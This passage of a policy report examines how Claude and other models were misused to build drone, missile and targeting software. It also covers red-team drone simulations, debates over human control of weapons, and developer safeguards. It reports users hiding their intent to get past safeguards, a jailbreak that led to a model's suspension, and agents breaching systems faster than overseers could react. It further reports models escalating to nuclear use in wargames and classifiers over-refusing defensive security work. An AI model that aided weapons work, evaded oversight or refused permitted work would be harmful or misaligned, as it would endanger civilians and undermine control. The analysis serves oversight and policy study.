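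The system could select its own targets, and one of its target categories was "person". No one would have had to approve a strike. If the swarm had worked as planned, it would have met both the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions of an autonomous weapon, unlike the typical Ukrainian attack drone.

The team used footage of fighting in Ukraine to teach the software to tell friend from enemy, and put Russian equipment on the friendly list. The team's demonstrations repeatedly used the same strike point in Ukraine's Donetsk region, and the planned missions covered front-line Ukrainian cities. Anthropic does not say whether the team tried to make the software distinguish soldiers from civilians, or how it would have done so.

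The team used Claude to write and test code on the ground, but it also planned to put a small language model on board to control whether a drone attacked, observed or returned to base. That would have been unusual, since most attack drones in this war rely on machine vision for their autonomy.

The project got as far as simulation and some work with real electronics. The team loaded low-level code onto circuit boards and set up small computers of the kind a drone might carry. Anthropic reports no flights or strikes. The work began in mid-May and the report covers activity up to August, so the team had at most three and a half months with Claude before Anthropic banned its accounts.

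Anthropic thinks the developers were a small group of freelancers who did both civilian and military work. They had ties to a regional university and to a research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. Anthropic linked nine accounts to them, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance jobs. The developers claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry, the National Technology Initiative and the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) compares the foundation to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anthropic could not verify the funding claims, and freelancers looking for customers have a reason to exaggerate their connections. If the claims are true, the team was closer to a defence contractor than to a group of enthusiasts.

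It is also unclear how much help Claude refused, because Anthropic's summary of the case mentions the bans but no blocked requests. The developers had been saving the code directly into their own files, so the bans ended their access to Claude but left them with all the code it had written.

### The rocket cell in northern Yemen

A group in northern Yemen, which Anthropic labels GTG-87001, got further with its hardware. It was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which is designed to manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. The group used Claude Code in place of engineers to write the software that steers and stabilises a missile in flight. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing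 the code.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours its members asked Claude to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon, but it could see only part of their programme.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests. Others got through because the members hid what the software was for. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built a set of simulation tools that runs offline and doesn't need Claude.

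*AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), published by GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, describes this as the first publicly known case of an armed group, rather than a government, using an off-the-shelf AI programming tool so extensively in place of engineers. Its author, Akash Shah, treats the cell as part of the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the area. That is plausible, because few other groups there could attempt to develop a ballistic missile, but Anthropic's summary gives the cell's location without naming an organisation.

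Shah also sees the Yemeni and Russian cases as signs of a pattern in which groups use AI to make up for a lack of engineers. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because Anthropic says the people in its weapons development cases already had access to the hardware they were working on and expertise in it. Claude seems to have replaced programmers on a team that knew something about rockets, which is a much smaller contribution than teaching beginners to build one.

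### Targets in Taiwan

The third case, GTG-17002, involved a decision-support system, like Maven, rather than a weapon. A user in China built a suite of about 16 modules for electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving an opponent's radar and communications) and for suppressing air defences. The suite estimated what the opponent's radars could detect and how well jamming would work. It then ranked targets by value and vulnerability, proposed which to suppress first and assigned jamming flights over a campaign of several days.

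Partway through the work, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar site, major air bases and batteries of Patriot missiles. Anthropic believes that the user was a defence researcher with links to Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The simulated scenario alone does not show that anyone planned an attack, and Anthropic does not report that anyone outside the project used the software or that its calculations were sound. The user went through 12 versions of the software, which suggests that they found Claude useful.

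Anthropic banned the accounts in this case too, but the researcher had already connected the suite to a second model on an internal network, where no outside company can switch it off.

Another user in China, probably associated with a defence manufacturer, used Claude to work on a system for intercepting torpedoes. Much of the output was paperwork, including a technical proposal of more than 200 pages to win work for the Chinese navy. After each draft, the user had Claude play a hostile expert and criticise it. This is far from building an autonomous weapon, but proposals and certification documents take up much of the time in any weapons programme.

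### Drone strikes in a simulator

On the day it published these cases, Anthropic also published tests by its Frontier Red Team, which studies what the company's models could do if misused. In three of the tests, models had to write flight software for a simulated small drone. Each model received a written brief, wrote its code and flew the drone. It then got the kind of data an engineer would collect from a test flight, and could revise the code before flying again.

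In the strike test, the drone had to hit a vehicle 300 to 450 metres away. The researchers marked the vehicle in the first camera image, so the software had to follow the target but not select it. The tested drone therefore resembles current Ukrainian drones more than the Russian team's swarm, and the test provides no evidence about how well software written by a model would select targets or spare civilians.

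The nine settings ranged from a parked, brightly coloured car in an open field to camouflaged and evading vehicles. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in each setting, or 540 in all. Every launch counted towards the score, including early ones, when the model was still finding its mistakes, so a model's finished code may have hit more often than its score suggests.

In the second test, the drone had to find a target and drop weights on it. For this test, the table shows the percentage of flights whose median miss was under five metres.

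| Test and setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, parked and clearly visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Strike, vehicle at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Strike, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Payload drop, moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under half |
| Payload drop, weaving target in gusting wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

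The strike scores fell sharply as the vehicle became harder to see. When its colours blended into the background, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8% of launches. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys. Dropping a weight on a stationary target was much easier, and even Kimi K3 managed it on 83% of flights.

The third test was to fly a route when the satellite navigation signal might be missing or false. With a good signal, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route. When the signal cut out, Opus 5 typically ended 15 to 20 metres from the destination, the two Mythos models just under 30, and Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 more than 100. All of them did badly when a false signal drifted slowly, and none succeeded in the hardest setting.

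With five trials per setting, the difference between 80% and 70% may not mean much, but the gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too large to dismiss for that reason. Opus 5 also did better on the strike test than the Mythos models. This matters because the misuse cases in the threat report involved models from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, and no weapons case involved a Mythos model, so extra safeguards on the Mythos models alone would have missed these cases.

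Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that models from a year earlier would have been worse at improving the software on a drone or missile. That is likely, given how much better models have become at programming in general. But the published drone results don't show this, because they compare recent models with one another, not with models from a year earlier.

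### Tests of finding people

The Red Team also tested the first steps of the kill chain. Besides the test of linking social media accounts described earlier, the models had to work out where 6,000 photos were taken without searching the internet. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres, and almost a quarter of its guesses were within one kilometre. The best players of the geography game GeoGuessr have a median error of 151 kilometres, though on different photos.

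In another test, models tried to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their posts. The best models had a median error of about 20 kilometres. At least one model got within a kilometre for 135 of the users, most of whom had mentioned something like a street, a venue or a student residence. Dissidents have reason to worry about these results, but the tests did not involve finding anyone on a battlefield in real time.

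The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that a single subscriber used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes the subscriber is a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service. The system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account.

### Floor or ceiling?

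Anthropic says its drone results are better read as a lower bound than an upper bound on what can be done with the models, because the models worked alone, without the internet or a library of finished solutions, and had only 12 or 15 flights per trial. A person working with a model would have the internet, finished solutions and more flights, and could also spot the model's mistakes. A human partner could probably have fixed many of the weaker models' failures.

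This is convincing as a claim about the simulator but less so as a claim about real drones, because the simulated world was much simpler than the real one. Its crude graphics made the camera image easier to interpret in some respects but also made vehicles easier to hide. Real drones can carry better cameras than the simulated one had, but their hardware varies from one unit to the next and breaks. Some of these differences would raise the scores and others would lower them, and no one can tell from a simulation which would matter more.

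Anthropic accepts that nothing can replace tests with hardware and that it did not measure uplift. It defends the simulations by saying that its investigators had already found people "successfully using models for this kind of work". In the two cases closest to the simulations, the users had succeeded in producing code. The only known field test seems to have failed, and the drone swarm may never have flown.

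How far open-weight models trail the best models depends on the task. Kimi K3 hit the vehicle about one-twelfth as often as Opus 5 over all settings. It was much closer at dropping weights on a moving target, and its median error in locating Twitter users' homes was only about six kilometres larger than the best model's. It roughly matched the best models at linking social media accounts on easy and medium tasks but fell behind on hard ones. With photographs, its median error was 385 kilometres, about ten times Mythos Preview's. So a group that runs its own model is at a large disadvantage if it wants guidance software or has only a photograph, and a much smaller one if it has a person's posts. Anthropic warns that the gap "should not be mistaken for safety", because it expects open-weight models to catch up.

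### What code cannot supply

A missile programme needs propellant, explosives, precise machining and a test site. *Looking West*, a study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes missiles and uncrewed vehicles as the Houthis' top priority and secure supply chains as one of their key objectives. The Houthis depend on smuggling, which better software would not change, and have worked with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and the Somali group al-Shabaab to bring material into the country.

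The Yemeni cell could change its code and run a simulation as often as it liked, but each real launch used up a rocket and might have attracted attention. AI can shorten the time between launches if it correctly diagnoses what went wrong. Anthropic does not report whether Claude did so.

These constraints are probably weaker for small drones than for missiles. Hobbyists can buy airframes, motors and cameras, and drones are cheap enough that a team can crash many of them. The Russian team seems to have needed little more than circuit boards, small computers and a rented server to get as far as it did. Warheads are still harder to get, and a swarm needs many drones that all work, but a shortage of programmers would have been a more serious obstacle for this team than for the people in Yemen.

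AI can also help with procurement. In one of the two remaining cases, a self-described procurement manager at a design bureau in Moscow used Claude to look for intermediaries and write to suppliers. The goods included German-made sensors, thousands of solar wafers for use in space and oxygen systems for aircrew. The manager's briefings to a director openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic found this especially hard to detect because each request looked like ordinary office work. Even with such help, a small armed group without the manager's design bureau and state customers would need money and a supplier willing to sell.

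### A company examining its own product

Security experts largely applauded the threat report, according to Martin (2026) in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, but it gives no overall figures for the misuse Anthropic detects. The six weapons cases could be nearly all there were or a small fraction. They also cover only Claude users whom Anthropic caught.

Anthropic has interests at stake. It was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, as the Associated Press noted in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (WDBO, 2026). It also uses the drone results to argue that democracies should protect their lead in advanced chips, a policy that would hold back its Chinese competitors, including the maker of Kimi K3. These interests don't mean the results are wrong. In the tests, Anthropic's own model was the best of the five at writing software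 to hit a vehicle, which is awkward for a company that wants to be seen as careful.

The weapons cases are harder for outsiders to check than the hacking cases, because code on a developer's own computer leaves no traces in other companies' records. Governments and United Nations panels have usually uncovered weapons programmes by examining recovered hardware, which they could do here only if someone found parts of the rocket or the drones.

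David Agranovich, who founded the team at Meta that disrupts such threats and now works at Google, pointed out that the public knows about these cases only because Anthropic investigated them and published what it found. If companies have no incentive or obligation to share their findings, he wrote, "they'll stop". Critical coverage of a company that discloses misuse could therefore leave the public knowing less about such misuse.

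John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI have to make value judgements for the whole of society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". Weapons software involves many such judgements, because crop-spraying drones and attack drones require the same skills. In the Russian case, Anthropic's staff decided that one account out of nine was building a weapon, and they added what they had learned to the classifiers that now screen other users' requests.

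## Why keep people in charge of these systems, and what speaks against it?

Anthropic's staff banned the people who were writing drone software, but only after Claude had written much of it. Oversight can also start before a system runs, when people can limit where it may operate and what it may attack. Once it is running, they can watch it and stop it, or they can approve each action. Some of the disagreement over human control arises because one side is defending limits set in advance while the other is arguing against approval of every action.

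### More targets, more mistakes

Every method of choosing targets makes mistakes, and a faster method can make more of them in a day. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do the work that a targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff had done during the Iraq war.

Suppose a headquarters has ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day, or 4,800 minutes between them. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, they can spend 4.8 minutes on each. If 5% of the proposals are wrong and the reviewers catch 60% of those, they stop 30 and let 20 through. If new software then proposes 5,000 targets a day, they have about 58 seconds for each.

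| Proposals | Time for each | Wrong proposals | Share caught | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 minutes | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 58 seconds | 250 | 60% | 150 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 58 seconds | 250 | 30% | 75 | 175 |

The second row assumes that reviewers are as accurate in one minute as in five. If rushing halves the share of mistakes they catch, 175 wrong targets get through. The headquarters may not notice, because its reviewers now catch 75 mistakes a day instead of 30, which looks like an improvement.

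*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output, generalizes this. If V is the number of outputs, p the share that are wrong and d the share of errors that reviewers catch, the institution learns of V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). Reviewers can check every output properly only if V times the time each one needs does not exceed the time they have. This headquarters would need 50 reviewers to return to 4.8 minutes per target. With ten reviewers who catch 30% of errors, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6% to bring missed errors back to 20.

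Supporters of faster software can reply that human planners also make mistakes, so the fair comparison is errors per strike. If the reviewers reject no valid targets, the share of approved targets that are wrong rises from about 2% to 3.6%, a much smaller increase than the almost ninefold rise in the number of wrong targets. This reply works if the armed force would have made 5,000 strikes anyway, but not if it makes more strikes because it has more targets.

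### Too fast to correct

To correct a mistake, a person must notice it, understand it and act before the harm is done. The agents in the PaperCut campaign breached 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Someone watching could have stopped the campaign, but probably not in time to prevent those breaches.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation". Repeated requests for approval tire people until they approve by reflex, and in time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a similar danger for a fighter pilot supervising armed drones. If the software quickly lists several targets, the pilot may not notice that one is a civilian aircraft.

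One objection to human oversight is that a person who is too slow to help only adds delay. This is a good reason not to require approval for every step, but people can still approve the few steps that are hard to reverse. The GTG-1002 hackers worked this way, letting their agents run at machine speed between a few approvals.

### Do people question the machine?

Review also fails if people defer to a machine that is wrong. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked as enemies or allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it had shown an enemy or an ally. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant could reconsider before deciding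 whether to fire a missile.

The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, little better than chance. The design probably exaggerates the problem, since participants had only a faint memory to go on and never learned whether they had been right. Changing an uncertain answer is reasonable if you think your partner is at least as good as you are. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to model real military procedures.

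Even specialists can trust a wrong AI suggestion over the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

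Kahn and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public. The public group came from an earlier survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer.

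Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and the public about 18%. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they learned that the adviser had been extensively tested. Training may explain the difference between cadets and the public, but the study can't prove it, partly because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

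Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which is probably an overestimate. They analysed 516 cadet trials, about the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so the "rejections" seem to include trials in which cadets were already right and had nothing to change. Still, rejecting good advice can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

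Over-reliance is an awkward argument for oversight because it also gives reason to doubt the value of a person's approval. It better supports giving reviewers time, training and information that doesn't come from the machine. Even then, their attention may not last. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with people supervising AI agents, participants dealt with 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, an occasional reminder that the system makes mistakes won't keep reviewers alert.

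### What the rules of war require

In armed conflict, three rules apply to every attack, whatever the weapon. Distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. They may not target civilians, or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose methods that minimize civilian harm.

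An attack that kills civilians can be lawful. If a tank is parked beside a block of flats, software may recognise the tank, which is most of what distinction requires. But whether destroying it justifies the likely deaths in the flats depends on what the tank is about to do, how many people are at home and whether the attacker could wait.

The ICRC argues that such rules presuppose human judgement about the particular situation, noting that part of the treaty text on precautions addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The user of an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement when activating it, for every strike it might make. This is manageable if the target is a warship or a military radar, which will almost certainly still be a lawful target an hour later, but much harder if it is a person, who may surrender, or a house that soldiers are using and may leave.

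Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, disagrees, arguing that the treaty prescribes an analysis without requiring a human to perform it, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. Jensen adds that states have not agreed that the law requires a person to select targets. SIPRI (2021) likewise describes the limits existing law places on autonomous weapons as disputed.

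*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) takes the less radical view that the principle of distinction governs how people use a weapon and does not make the weapon itself unlawful. An autonomous anti-tank weapon that might confuse a bulldozer with a tank could be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful near a building site. Surrendering soldiers have to make their intention clear, and the article argues that machines can recognise raised hands or laid-down weapons. The law also judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so a pilot isn't required to notice a wounded soldier whom infantry would see.

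In practice, the ICRC's position and this one have much in common, because both require a person to decide beforehand where and when a weapon is safe to use. They differ mainly over attacks on people and places where civilians move around. Jensen's view leaves more to the machine, and it is hardest to accept on proportionality. No agreed scale exists for weighing a civilian's life against a military advantage, so it is unclear how anyone would show that a machine had weighed them well.

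### Who answers for the result

Blame usually depends on what someone knew or could control, but an autonomous system may do something that nobody chose, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. For weapons, the ICRC holds that commanders and combatants remain accountable for judging whether their attacks are lawful.

Sceptics can point out that responsibility is often unclear even without AI, as the reported human failures before the Minab strike suggest. Requiring a signature may also put the blame on the wrong person. In the imaginary headquarters, a reviewer with 58 seconds per target would answer for a missed mistake, while the commander who multiplied the workload by five might not.

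Israel's use of Lavender, a system that searched data on suspected combatants in Gaza, may illustrate this. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to judge the targets it proposed. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders made the most important decision before any operator saw a name. The argument from responsibility therefore supports keeping records of who set the workload and the acceptable error rate, as well as who approved each strike.

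### Language models in imaginary crises

A wrong strike can also start or widen a war. One part of this danger is bad advice, which researchers have tested for by asking language models to lead imaginary countries or recommend what real ones should do. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

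In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could also announce one action but take another.

In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. In two other cases, a model chose a slightly less extreme action, and the game's random accidents turned it into all-out war.

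GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Deadlines seemed to make a large difference, but the games with and without them also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. Even so, a model that appears restrained in one test may behave very differently in another.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports low rates of nuclear use, but these may be consistent with Payne's results. The researchers gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, including 76 about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers. But Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both players. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games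 would include at least one strike. The pressure to win in Payne's scenarios may account for much of the remaining difference.

The models' inconsistency matters more for oversight. Each model answered every prompt five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A staff officer who asked once could not tell that a second try might produce a different recommendation.

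Wording also affects what models recommend. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised possible US coercion. Emphasising law and self-determination reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) changed only the language in a game where launching was always the best move. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

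These experiments provide little evidence of how often a real government would go to war on a model's advice. Payne used fictional states, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Newer models have replaced those in both studies. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their leaders could still receive assessments that a model helped to write, so staff should at least ask the model important questions more than once and in different words, and be able to do the analysis without it.

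### Abilities that once needed a large organisation

The need for a large staff used to be a check on violence and crime, although an unreliable one. A government or gang that needed hundreds of skilled people had to find, pay and trust them, and any of them could refuse to take part or expose the operation. AI weakens that check by reducing how many people an operation needs, as it did for the missile cell in Yemen and the PaperCut attacker. The ICRC's campaign paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes such weapons as already "spreading fast".

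The risk of misuse is a good reason to control who gets dangerous abilities, but a poor reason to require human approval. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model won't add an approval step just because a law requires it. Stricter rules for armies and security companies might leave the least scrupulous users with the fewest limits. To reach such users, oversight has to work through something they depend on, like a company's service or a supply of parts.

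### Jamming, fatigue and fast attacks

The first practical argument against human control is that jamming can cut the radio link, leaving an operator unable to approve a strike or stop a drone. This is a reason not to rely on last-moment approval or live supervision. Commanders can still decide beforehand what a drone may attack, in which area and for how long, and have it shut itself down afterwards. Removing the operator also leaves the drone open to enemy interference, because an enemy who can jam a link can also deceive sensors.

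People can also be worse judges than machines. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) reports that some supporters believe autonomous weapons could harm civilians less than weapons people operate. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges critics who reject these weapons because machines lack human understanding and compassion. Soldiers do not always show either, especially when exhausted or afraid.

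The evidence that machines judge better than people is weaker than the argument implies. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* tested people searching for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software didn't improve their performance when they were alert, but with its help their detection didn't get worse when they were tired. Tired participants also became more confident in their false alarms. This is a reason to distrust an exhausted person as the final check, but someone still has to show that the machine makes fewer mistakes in the conditions where it will be used, and withdraw it if it doesn't. Unlike tired soldiers, who don't all make the same mistake at once, a faulty model can repeat its mistake in every weapon that uses it.

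Defence against fast attacks is the clearest case for letting a machine act before a person approves. A ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and a company may need to disconnect an infected computer before an intruder reaches the next one. Armed forces have used automatic close-in defences for years. The ICRC notes that operators can usually intervene, and that most autonomous weapons operate only where civilians are absent or excluded. Requiring a person to approve every shot would defeat the purpose of these systems, but limits on place and target make them easier to trust. The case is weaker for attackers, who usually choose when to begin and often have time to check again.

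### Rivals without restraint

Fear of a less cautious rival is the objection that could apply to every kind of oversight. If all limits reduce speed or flexibility, an army or hacking unit that accepts none will have an advantage. In a simple example from Payne's games, GPT-5.2 usually held back when there were no deadlines, its opponents took advantage, and it lost every game against another model. However, the games counted some outcomes as victories even after nuclear weapons had been used, so winning them is a questionable measure of national success.

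The strength of the objection depends on how much a limit hinders the army that accepts it. Approving every strike by hand could be a serious handicap against an enemy who doesn't. Testing a weapon before use, restricting its targets and recording its decisions take little time in battle, and an army has selfish reasons to do all three, since a weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle wastes ammunition and may hit friendly forces. A government that fears falling behind therefore has reason to drop individual approval for missile defence, but much less reason to send out weapons whose behaviour its commanders can't predict.

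## What can AI developers do to prevent such use, and how well does it work?

A company that sells access to an AI model has to decide, often within seconds, which of millions of strangers to help. Its safeguards work in sequence. The company can check who opens an account and set rules for what customers may do. The model may refuse a request, and if it doesn't, a filter may block it. Staff can watch accounts over time, ban users and warn others. Anthropic has one team that writes policies, influences the model's training, tests its answers and enforces the rules as requests come in.

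The public evidence on these layers is lopsided, because companies can describe the attackers they caught but not the ones they missed.

### Accounts and rules

Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to come back, and they give investigators a name. They don't help when attackers use somebody else's account. The ShinyHunters affiliates ran their agents on keys stolen from companies, so the accounts belonged to real customers who would have passed an identity check.

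A usage policy lists what customers may not do. Under the terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, even vetted security professionals may not destroy data or devices on a large scale, knock services offline, cause physical damage, extort money or interfere with elections. The terms also forbid "any request with stated malicious intent". A policy can't stop anyone by itself, but it makes the limits clear to honest customers and gives the company grounds to ban those who ignore them. The rule about stated intent doesn't catch people who lie about their intent, as the hackers behind GTG-1002 did.

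### What the model refuses

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models carried out requests for advanced hacking work, such as combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with every safeguard on and 2.0% with the filters around the model removed, so its training accounted for nearly all the refusals of these requests.

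OpenAI also trained a version of the same model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to help approved security professionals. It completed 95.0% of the requests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained that it still refused too much.

These are OpenAI's own tests, and they don't show what happens when a user tells a convincing lie. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its network, asks for much the same help as a criminal hacker, and the model can't check with the company whether it agreed to the test. Refusals also work badly when no single request looks harmful, as with the Moscow procurement manager whose messages to suppliers read like ordinary office work.

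### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate model that reads requests and answers and flags or blocks forbidden ones. A company can update it after a new case of misuse without retraining the main model. Anthropic introduced real-time classifiers for hacking alongside Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explains that the classifiers block by default anything that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or copying out data in bulk.

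The filters on Anthropic's public models now go much further than that. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes them as conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work", and says the company is still trying to make them stop fewer harmless coding requests.

Determined users do get past safeguards. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 after a 19-day suspension that followed one such bypass. The company also introduced a five-level scale for rating how serious bypasses are and invited outside researchers to report new ones. The scale is useful because a bypass that produces one forbidden paragraph is a much smaller problem than one that gets past all of the model's safeguards.

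Anthropic added classifiers for weapons development after it found people using Claude for that purpose. It concedes that they will be imperfect because the engineering is dual-use, but argues that it is better to "implement something and iterate on it" than to leave the risk alone. A classifier can recognise a weapons project more easily when a user mentions a warhead or names a category of human target, as the Russian swarm developers did, but users can leave these details out. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many weapons projects the classifiers would catch or how many hobbyists they would interrupt.

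### Ten thousand false alarms

Malicious use is rare, so even an accurate classifier is hard to rely on. Suppose a company handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 90% of the malicious sessions and flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones. It then flags 90 malicious sessions and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged sessions is malicious.

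Now suppose the company adds a second check, which keeps 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones.

| | Malicious sessions | Innocent sessions | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Left after the second check | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

If an investigator needs half an hour for each flagged session, the classifier alone creates about 5,000 hours of work. Adding the second check cuts this to about 90 hours, which a small team can do in a week, but the company then misses 19 malicious sessions instead of 10. The improvement also depends on the second check using different information, such as the account's history, because a second classifier that processes the same text in the same way would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

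The company still has to decide what to do at the first flag. Blocking at once interrupts 10,000 innocent sessions, but waiting lets 90 malicious sessions continue until the second check.

The classifier's false alarms will fall heavily on people like security researchers, who ask about exploits and stolen passwords all day. If 20,000 of the 10 million sessions are legitimate security research and account for half of the false alarms, the classifier blocks a quarter of researchers' sessions, even though its error rate over all innocent sessions is still 0.1%. For everybody else, it wrongly blocks about one session in 2,000, and most of them will never notice.

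In practice, safeguards also seem to block some defensive work. AppSec Santa describes asking Claude how a worm that attacks Claude Code was stealing access tokens, and getting a policy violation notice instead of an answer. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from all the leading models. Hugging Face had the same problem with a closed model in July.

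### Watching accounts over time

A hacking campaign or a weapons project takes many sessions, which gives the company more chances to detect it. Suppose a classifier catches only 30% of malicious sessions. If a user has ten such sessions and the classifier's mistakes are independent, it has a 97% chance of flagging at least one. Even if that flag is weak evidence by itself, it can lead staff to review everything the account has done.

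This works much less well for telling attackers from researchers. With the invented figures above, a legitimate researcher also has a 94% chance of being flagged at least once in ten sessions. To tell them apart, staff or additional software have to check what the person is doing and for whom.

Monitoring over time also requires records. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some businesses can't accept this retention because their prompts contain confidential code or customers' data, and Anthropic lets eligible customers who already have an exemption from it stay exempt. The company is also building a system to monitor records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, exempt customers are a gap in the monitoring, though they are probably among those the company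 knows best.

Users can also spread their work across several accounts so that no single one looks suspicious. Of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the Russian drone team, eight were used only for ordinary freelance work.

### Bans and warnings

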